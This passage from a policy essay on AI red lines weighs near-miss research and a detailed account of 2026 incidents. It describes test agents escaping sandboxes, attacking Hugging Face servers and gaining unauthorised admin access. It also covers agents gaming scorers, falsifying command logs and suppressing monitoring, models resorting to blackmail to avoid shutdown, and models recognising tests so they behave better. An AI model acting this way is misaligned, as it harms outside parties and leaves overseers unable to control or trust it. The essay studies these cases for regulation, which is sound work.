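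March and his colleagues noticed that a near collision between aircraft supports two opposite conclusions. It shows that the danger is real, because the aircraft nearly hit each other, but it may also show that the safeguards work, because the aircraft missed. The researchers saw no general way to decide which conclusion an organisation should draw. The false alarms of the Cold War leave the same doubt.

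They also distinguished reliable learning, in which people come to share a stable and public interpretation of what happened, from valid learning, which helps them predict and control what happens next. A court's ruling is reliable even when it is mistaken, because later judges and lawyers have to treat it as the answer. Engineers at three organisations had valid knowledge about Davis-Besse, but no one turned it into an interpretation that every plant had to accept.

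Later experiments tested which conclusion people tend to draw. In the first study in Dillon and Tinsley's *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), students and NASA employees and contractors judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who, short of time, had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. One group read that the mission succeeded. A second read that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be well positioned. A third read that the same problem destroyed the spacecraft because the sun was in the wrong position. The manager's decisions were identical in all three versions. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager who lost the spacecraft.

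A second set of studies looked at how people act after near misses. Participants drove a simulated rover across Mars and decided each day whether to continue. Students could earn payoffs based on their performance. Participants learned that a severe dust storm was 95% likely and that driving through one carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel damage, so driving on meant a 38% chance of losing the rover. Dillon and Tinsley gave only one group a paragraph about earlier storms that the rover had survived. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, they and Madsen reported that about 75% of those who knew of the earlier escapes drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

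Taking comfort from a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose engineers think a storm's chance of wrecking the rover's wheels is equally likely to be 40% or 10%. If the rover then survives three storms, the 40% figure becomes much less plausible, and their overall estimate should fall from 25% to about 17%. But both groups of participants accepted that the chance of wheel failure was 40%, and those who knew about the near misses felt more comfortable with that risk without lowering their estimate of it.

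This result is a problem for the NRC's approach, which assumes that people will treat a near miss as a warning once someone has estimated its risk correctly, because everyone in the rover study had the correct risk estimate.

The way a near miss is described affects how people respond to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked people to make decisions about evacuating from a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. The participants had differing amounts of real experience with these hazards. They took more risk after near misses that they could read as disasters that did not occur, as in the rover study. Near misses that they could recognise as disasters that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the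 first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". She believes that they change how bad people imagine the consequences will be more than how likely they think the event is.

Expertise gives only limited protection against misreading near misses. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people with a professional interest in risk, like members of the public, were less likely to buy flood insurance after reading about near misses. Pilots seem to have a similar weakness. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, reports a study in which the outcome of a flight influenced how pilots judged the decisions behind it.

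Most of this evidence comes from people reading short scenarios, and real behaviour may be less lopsided. Dillon describes a study of people in South Carolina who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, only for it to hit North Carolina. When Hurricane Fran approached later that summer, the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor influence on whether they left again. But the scenario results do fit what happened after Davis-Besse. A plant manager who heard that a valve had stuck and that operators had closed it within 20 minutes could easily have concluded that operators can handle a stuck valve. To conclude the opposite, the manager would also have needed to hear that the reactor was at 9% power and that the operators had been working against their own pumps.

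### When a near miss can replace a breach

A near miss can provide some of the evidence that a breach would if it followed the route that the real harm would take. Davis-Besse fits this condition almost perfectly, since Three Mile Island had the same kind of reactor, the same fault and the same mistake by operators. If an AI system tries to copy itself to an outside server and fails because it mistypes a password, engineers may learn little about a system that would plan the attempt over weeks and hide it. The less the route resembles the feared one, the more a regulator has to rely on theory to connect them, and the near miss then adds little to what the theory already implied.

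Someone must also know which safeguards were left and how likely each was to fail. Engineers can test a diesel generator every month, and they allow for causes that could disable two safeguards at once. In the storm example, multiplying 5% by 2% gave 1 in 1,000. If whatever stops the second generator would also stop the steam-driven pump, the probability is 5%, which is 50 times higher. Equipment fails together when it shares a defect, such as a bad batch of parts, but an AI system acting against its operators could look for the safeguard that still holds and try to defeat it. Failure rates from ordinary testing might therefore be a poor guide to how close it came to succeeding. This is probably the biggest obstacle to scoring a near loss of control the way the NRC scores a stuck valve.

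There have to be many reports, from many companies. A single near miss leaves too much room for argument about luck, and even a conclusion drawn from 74 can depend on two of them. Getting that many requires that people be able to report a mistake without ruining themselves, and probably also requires a neutral body to receive the reports, as in aviation. The handful of AI developers compete with one another and might be sued over what they disclose, so they will not produce that many reports unless the law makes reporting safe or compulsory.

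Even a well-scored near miss shows only how close some conduct came to causing harm, not how close is acceptable. The NRC chose one in a million as a matter of policy, and could not have derived that figure from incidents such as stuck valves, however many it recorded. Once a regulator has decided how much risk of the final harm it will accept, near misses could help it decide which earlier step an AI red line should prohibit.

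Finally, someone has to be responsible for deciding what the event means and making others act on it. A crash or a meltdown forces that decision because people have died or a reactor has to be cleaned up, but after a near miss everyone can return to work. The NRC could have ordered every Babcock & Wilcox plant to change its instructions in 1978. One of its officials had described the danger, but until Three Mile Island the agency had no office responsible for deciding what operators in Pennsylvania needed to know about a harmless event in Ohio.

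## AI incidents of 2026 as survivable cases

At OpenAI, too, warnings reached people who did not act on them. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing left their test environment without being told to and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. The damage was small enough for companies, researchers and state governments to study the incident, and it is probably the best documented case so far of AI systems acting outside their operators' control.

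### From the first message to the disclosure

An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task with software tools. OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some tasks may have no solution. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a place to leave messages for each other, and then a way onto the internet.

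The dates below come from OpenAI, except for the date of the 27 June alert, which comes from *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission |
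| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about the agents' activity; staff on call decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 5 July | After agents overload an internal service, security staff begin repairs that also wipe the message board |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests set up another board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the attack public |
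| 19–20 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the tests before the break-in. The managers who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did not know about the earlier incident at Davis-Besse.

The scale became clear only in late August, when Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

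The agents had already worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task, although early reports said they were after the answers to their test. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would also read the record of their work to check that they had used the specified flaw. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

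Sabin reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal and into an account at another service. On 19 July they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys. OpenAI said none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

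### Three researchers and six days

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

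The terms were narrow. They covered only 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the messages in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own cloud. The three could not query the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. They had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs, and not to investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they flag.

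Nobody could have read all that material in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have. The records were also slightly unreliable, because in about 7% of the transcripts agents had made the log show a different command from the one they ran. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials of a way to fool the scorer, but the same trick would mislead a human investigator or a judge.

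Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations, though it is a precedent only in the sense that another company could copy it. Jackson and Ford (2026) object in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the company that built the model chose who investigated and what they saw, and that the same will be true next time. Both points seem fair. Without the inquiry, people would probably still believe that a few agents had gone looking for an answer key, but it did not cover several of the questions a court would ask first.

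### A loss of control, a warning or a badly built test

Three days after the disclosure, Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers saw the incident as the first real-world case of the loss of control researchers had long feared. It did not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. OpenAI stopped the test runs, quarantined the research model and accepted delays to its research. On the scale Stix and colleagues use, the incident was a "deviation", or at most a "bounded" loss of control. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and do dangerous things that no human directed.

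Security specialists were less impressed. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer who has audited systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that test environments of this kind are notoriously insecure and that one with any outside connection was never sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems. On this view, OpenAI built an insecure test environment and turned off its warning systems.

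In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the law professor Kate Klonick argues that OpenAI described its own failure as proof of how powerful its models are, shortly before a planned sale of shares to the public. She does not think the company staged the incident, and she grants that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication. But she worries that lawmakers who accept the company's story will choose the wrong remedy. A kill switch is meant for a machine too powerful to control otherwise. If the problem is a firm that cuts corners, the firm needs audits of its test environments, mandatory incident reports and liability for harm to others. A wrong choice would also be hard to undo, as Europe's cookie notices have shown.

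The detailed reports came out four weeks after Klonick wrote on 29 July, and they support much of her case. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. The reports also describe behaviour that careless testing does not explain. A gap in a container lets agents out, but it does not explain why hundreds of them divided up the work, or accepted likely failure on their own task so that others could learn something useful. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, admits that even she had expected only a few agents to try to steal answers, separately or as part of one group. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) takes the sensible middle position that this was a major security failure and OpenAI turned it into publicity, but the implications are real.

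The content of a red line depends on which reading prevails. If the container was at fault, the line should prohibit testing dangerous models in any environment with a route to the internet. If the agents were at fault, a better container only delays further incidents, and the line should concern what a developer may train. The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) lean towards the second view, since they do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

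### Bills, subpoenas and a lawsuit, but no ruling

In the fog cases, a court would choose between such readings and its choice would bind the next driver, but nobody has yet made such a choice for the Hugging Face incident.

The day after the disclosure, two members of Congress unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. As Klonick describes it, the bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build the means to shut down or throttle their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have broken state and federal law (*Pennsylvania Attorney General's Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama opened an investigation the same month (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). None of these steps produced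 a finding about what OpenAI or its agents had done.

California came closest to getting a decision when it sued OpenAI on 16 November, almost four months after the disclosure. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

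The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. California alleges in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it from Hugging Face. OpenAI said in its August report that its own security alert led it to the agents and that it then notified Hugging Face. A trial could settle that and force OpenAI to produce records that the outside researchers never saw. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

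As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the incident. A court might never rule on it, since the parties could settle, as Character.AI and Google agreed to do with the families who sued them.

Even a complete victory for California would clarify only part of the law. The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, so the judge would decide whether OpenAI misled people and endangered the public. The ruling could resemble *Bridges* and list precautions that a developer must take before testing a dangerous model. The financial penalties could be small, since the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, roughly what Wijk and colleagues' analysis cost in computing credits. The court could count many more violations, and orders to change OpenAI's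 practices or surrender profits would matter more.

Federal hacking law is no clearer. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company is liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an autonomous agent does the hacking.

None of these laws requires a finding on whether an AI system crossed a behaviour red line. The IDAIS statement does contain red lines that are relevant to the incident. One bans "unduly" gaining power. The agents took administrator rights that nobody had given them, which looks undue on almost any reading, but a defender could say that they sought the access only to pass a test. Another bans autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Five datasets and four code repositories might fall short of that, or a tribunal might hold that control of a company's servers is harm enough.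 A ruling either way would have helped the next developer see where the line is. But the IDAIS statement has no tribunal, so anyone can still cite the July 2026 incident for either conclusion.

### The other incidents

Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found three unrelated cases of its models behaving much as OpenAI's had. Meta made a similar disclosure.

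A further Anthropic report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, described unintended actions by Claude models on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did no harm, but they called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to press reports in October.

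There are evidently many more cases. Xinhua reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made 27 of them public. The total is higher than the NRC's count of precursors for a whole decade. An AI regulator with that many reports might learn a lot from them, but each company currently decides what counts as an incident and what to publish. Existing law seldom requires disclosure. Booth explains that the thresholds in California and New York were too high to require OpenAI to disclose the July attack, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack.

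### Whether the lessons apply to stronger systems

Suppose that OpenAI disclosed every incident and a court judged each one. The cases would still all concern systems that people managed to stop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think this problem is close to fatal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide the future at the point where an AI system could first defeat humanity if it tried. Engineers do all their testing before that point, but their methods have to work after it, when a failure would leave nobody to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot retrieve to repair. A method could pass every test beforehand and still fail, because the systems it was tested on could not have defeated humanity.

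After the July incident, OpenAI ran its monitors on the agents' written reasoning and found the monitors very effective, because the agents had written down what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents went to great lengths to falsify the record of their commands but didn't seem to try to falsify their reasoning. A system that could prevail over people, and had reason to, would also have reason to keep its plans out of anything they might read. Catching the July agents therefore doesn't establish that a monitor would catch such a system.

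Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers have to succeed on the first attempt where failure would be catastrophic, but he thinks they can learn from smaller failures first, since weaker systems can fail in similar ways and researchers can reproduce those failures and test remedies. He concedes that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they go on, or makes clear which small failures they should study. He therefore thinks the lack of a second attempt makes the problem much harder for institutions than for science.

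The July record partly supports Christiano, because OpenAI learned from the failure in the ordinary scientific sense. It traced the attack to causes it could examine. Cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training had sometimes rewarded it. The agents also rarely gave up on impossible tasks and adopted other agents' goals too readily. In one case, an agent wrote that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after another agent posted "GO". OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from other agents that lack authority.

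It is hard to check whether the remedy worked. If agents stop posting messages to each other after the new training, they may have lost the tendency, or they may have learned to do it where the monitors don't look. An engineer could probably tell which with the July agents, because they were so open in their reasoning. With a more capable system, she would be relying on the same monitors that might be missing the messages. Boone notes that, according to the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also says OpenAI found a month later that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

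Cotra's view is between the two camps, though closer to that of Yudkowsky and Soares. She thinks she learned a great deal from the investigation, but doubts there will be another warning as clear, since later agents could cover their tracks better and companies could play down what they find. In late August she wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. These are one person's impressions, but she had seen more of the evidence than almost anyone outside OpenAI.

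The argument from hidden plans is strongest against what engineers learned about detection. It is weaker against what they learned about training, provided that developers train stronger systems in roughly the same way, and it hardly affects what OpenAI learned about its own staff. Responders to the company's most severe monitoring alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would have been useful in June and will remain so for stronger systems, as long as responders still receive an alert.

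### How close the agents came to something worse

The Hugging Face attack was a near miss relative to a permanent loss of control. A regulator might want to score it by how likely it was to lead to that outcome, much as the NRC scores a stuck valve at a nuclear plant by the chance that it would lead to core damage.

OpenAI reports that the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face if it had been running in July. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, models were up to 100 or more times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. An analyst could treat these figures like the failure rate of a backup generator.

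The failure rates are less reliable than they look. OpenAI had improved its latest monitors specifically to recognise what the July agents did. If the August system included those improvements, it was tested on behaviour it had been designed to catch. An analyst also cannot simply multiply the rates together, because the safeguards may not fail independently. The secrets that agents could read on OpenAI's cloud included credentials from its security monitoring tool, so getting past one safeguard might have given them the means to disable another.

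It is also unclear what limited the damage. Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until well after the threat had been contained there, so OpenAI's safeguards had little to do with it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' activity had dropped sharply by 12 July, partly because many of their runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the researchers identified, and partly because Hugging Face held nothing useful about the scorer. Those conditions were specific to one test, as the 9% power level was to the Davis-Besse incident. An analyst would have to decide whether to hold them fixed or assume that the next group of agents might run longer and find what it was looking for.

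The agents' own reluctance was another possible safeguard, and some refused to take part, including one that wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and left. But of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. A score would depend most on the probability that they would have continued if the next step had endangered people's lives. OpenAI's terms excluded that question from the inquiry, and the July transcripts would have been little help in answering it anyway, because the agents had no reason to hurt anyone in order to fool a scorer. Testing this would require giving agents such a reason in an environment where they could do no harm.

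## Controlled tests: can a staged breach serve as a case?

To stage a breach, researchers give an AI agent an ordinary task in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks the agent can reach. They design the task so that the easiest way to finish it crosses a red line. If the sandbox contains the agent, the breach harms no one.

In one simple early test, in 2025, Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won a fair game, but it hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, as Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*. In a more alarming test that Anthropic published that June, models managing a fictional company's email found messages showing that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and leading models from several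 other companies usually responded with blackmail.

### Running the same case again

Engineers can restore a sandbox to its starting state and run the same agent again with a clearer instruction or a weaker temptation. By changing one fact at a time, they can find out which facts affect what the agent does. A judge in the fog cases cannot rerun an accident with a working headlamp to find out whether the driver would still have hit the cyclist, so she has to rely on the lawyers' arguments.

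Repeating a staged test also produces evidence that no society could collect from real breaches, and nobody has to survive a disaster to obtain it. If an agent completes 300 runs of a scenario without a breach, testers can exclude a breach rate above about 1% for that scenario, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30,000 clean runs, they could exclude a rate above about 1 in 10,000. These rates measure how often a system crosses a line, not *q*, the chance that a breach is unrecoverable.

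*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Anthropic built. Siren gives models routine tasks in sandboxes that the company has weakened on purpose, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then misbehaved far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. At least some of the breaches therefore seem to have come from models that had not been told the rules.

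*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of how often different developers' agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

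### What a percentage leaves out

Anthropic's results depend heavily on which act counts as the breach. If the line forbids leaving the sandbox, recent Claude models cross it in at least one case in five. If it forbids using what lies outside, Mythos 5.2 crosses it in about one scenario in 30. More runs would make both figures more accurate but would not help anyone choose between the two lines, just as observing more stuck valves could not have helped the NRC decide how much risk to accept.

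An average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean that it cheats every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or about one time in 12 in all of them. The first pattern would point to a specific fault that a developer could fix and a regulator could describe in a rule, while the second would be much harder to write a rule about.

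The rates also don't predict how often agents misbehave at work, since O'Rahilly and Kaviani made their scenarios tempting on purpose. Even within a test, the count may be too low. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. The US standards agency NIST gives the same warning about its count of successful cheating, which it made by having people confirm each case that its software detected in old test records.

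The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives the usual reason for caring about such small offences. The inference is reasonable for a careless model but weaker for a calculating one, which might behave well as long as little is at stake.

### Models that recognise the test

A model that knows it is in a test may behave better than it otherwise would. AISI gave a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. The model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

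A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act on that suspicion, and a cautious model might consider it everywhere. But the effect could be large. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its measured rate of misbehavior is 0.04 × 0.5, or 2%. If it suspects one in only 10% of real tasks, its rate there is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 behaves this differently in tests and real tasks, but a measured rate of about 3% cannot rule it out.

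Older results show the effect can be large. In one version of the 2025 blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 7% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test. Because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, the comparison does not prove that its belief caused the difference, though that is the obvious explanation.

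Researchers cannot simply discard the runs in which a model mentions a test, because models can recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. Engineers can instead look for signs of recognition inside the model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that when Anthropic looked for these signs in Mythos 5.2, it linked test awareness to something the model chose to do in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. To use these tests as evidence, researchers also need to estimate whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much, which cheema says Anthropic hardly did.

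Without it, good results are hard to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no case of it. AISI later found no spontaneous sabotage by two newer models, but could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew it was a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, concludes that such awareness "undermines the evidentiary basis for evaluations". Test awareness could also explain the drop from 39% to about 3% in Anthropic's sandbox test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness made newer models behave better in a related evaluation.

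Car regulators have had this problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while it lasted, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly argues that testing AI before release is necessary but that control should rest mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. These measures would catch a model that misbehaves in daily use but not one that waits to misbehave until nobody could stop it, which is the kind of model a red line against loss of control most needs to cover.

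### How designers shape the result

The blackmail test was designed to leave the models few other ways to avoid being shut down. Its result therefore shows what a model does in that situation, but gives little idea of how often a model would face it.

A small change in a test's design can affect the result as much as a change of model. AISI once misconfigured a cyber test, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage. If the task had been solvable, the same model might have completed it without doing any of this and looked harmless.

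Ward objects to letting an AI system break the law to measure how far it will go. The objection has some force when a test touches real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs of another cyber test. Before resuming its riskiest tests, AISI tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor runs as they happened (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). But AISI had allowed internet access to give agents the tools a real attacker would have. A closed sandbox protects outsiders better and probably also makes the test easier for the AI to recognise.

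### The deleted file as a case

One of Gray Swan's scenarios is ordinary enough to work through as a judge might. Several teams at a company share a build cache, a store of files that saves programmers from rebuilding software. Someone asks an agent to free up space in the cache. The agent deletes a 9,100 MB file that another team is still using, then finishes without filing a report. Suppose the red line forbids an agent from destroying other people's work without permission.

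The judge would start with the exact wording of the instruction. A request to free up space permits the agent to delete something. If the instruction or the cache's rules protected files in use, the agent disobeyed. If no such rule existed, whoever wrote the task deserves part of the blame. The missing report counts against the agent only if someone had told it to file one.

Intent is harder to establish. The log would show whether the agent had checked who was using the file, and its written reasoning might show how it interpreted the answer. The same difficulty arose in a real event, when a researcher asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job and the model ended similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* calls this reckless, but adds that the word does not generally imply anything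 about the model's internal reasoning. In criminal law, recklessness usually means that a person knew of a risk and took it anyway. A judge would have to find some equivalent of that knowledge in the agent, or drop the mental element and consider only its conduct. The second option seems more practical for a behaviour red line, since the developer or operator, not the agent, would answer for the breach.

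Test recognition complicates this further, because an agent that thought the other team was fictional may have seen no one to harm. That belief would be a poor excuse, since agents can be wrong about it. In four incidents that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models got into real companies' systems after being told in their instructions that they were in a simulation.

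The judge would next consider the safeguards, asking why the agent was able to delete another team's file, whether a backup existed, and whether the agent could have asked someone first. If the company had locked files while they were in use, the agent could have tried to delete this one and failed, and the judge would be reviewing a near miss.

Programmers can usually rebuild a cached file, so the other team might lose an afternoon of work. Deleting the only copy of a hospital's records without checking could lead to deaths. The judge would have to decide whether to rule on the lost afternoon of work or on the habit of deleting things without checking.

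A laboratory could help here by repeating the breach with one detail changed, which no witness can do. Suppose the agent deletes the file in 30 of 100 runs, and engineers then attach a note naming the team using it. If deletions fall to two, the agent had mostly deleted the file because it didn't know anyone was using it, and a rule requiring such notes would solve most of the problem. If it still deletes the file 30 times, it is disregarding what it has read, and a regulator would have good reason to restrict what it may delete.

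On these facts, the agent probably broke a workplace rule but did not come close to crossing a red line. A ruling could still be useful to developers. It might require an agent to ask before taking any step it cannot reverse, unless it has established that the step harms no one else. If applied to power stations or laboratories instead of a cache, the same rule would be close to a behaviour red line.

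### Who could give the ruling

For now, the developer often judges the results itself. When an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files beyond it, Anthropic rated the incident "low severity". That rating may well be right, but it doesn't bind other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic decided Mythos 5.2's biology results fell short of its next danger threshold without making clear what result would have reached it. He agreed with that decision and thinks most such decisions are good. Still, outsiders cannot learn where a line is from results that the company has placed below it.

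The public bodies that run tests do not issue rulings either. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, treats cheating mainly as something that spoils its measurements. As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have treated a test result on its own as a breach of a red line, although such a decision could have gone largely unnoticed. California's suit against OpenAI arose from a test, but the state is suing over what the agents did outside it.

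Even with a willing judge, a staged breach is hard to use as precedent because test scenarios need to stay private, and later actors can follow a precedent only if they can read the facts. A model trained on a scenario may recognise it or have learned the expected answer, so Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. A tribunal could publish each scenario after ruling on it, but engineers would then have to keep writing new ones.

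The law already treats some staged breaches as real ones. In Britain, officials send teenagers into shops to try to buy alcohol, and a shop that sells to them commits an offence even if nobody drinks it, because the law forbids the sale itself. A law against an AI system leaving its sandbox could work the same way, since the whole forbidden act can take place in a test. But a test can't include a permanent loss of control, because the people running it must be able to end it.

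## Hypothetical cases: drawing lines from events that have not happened

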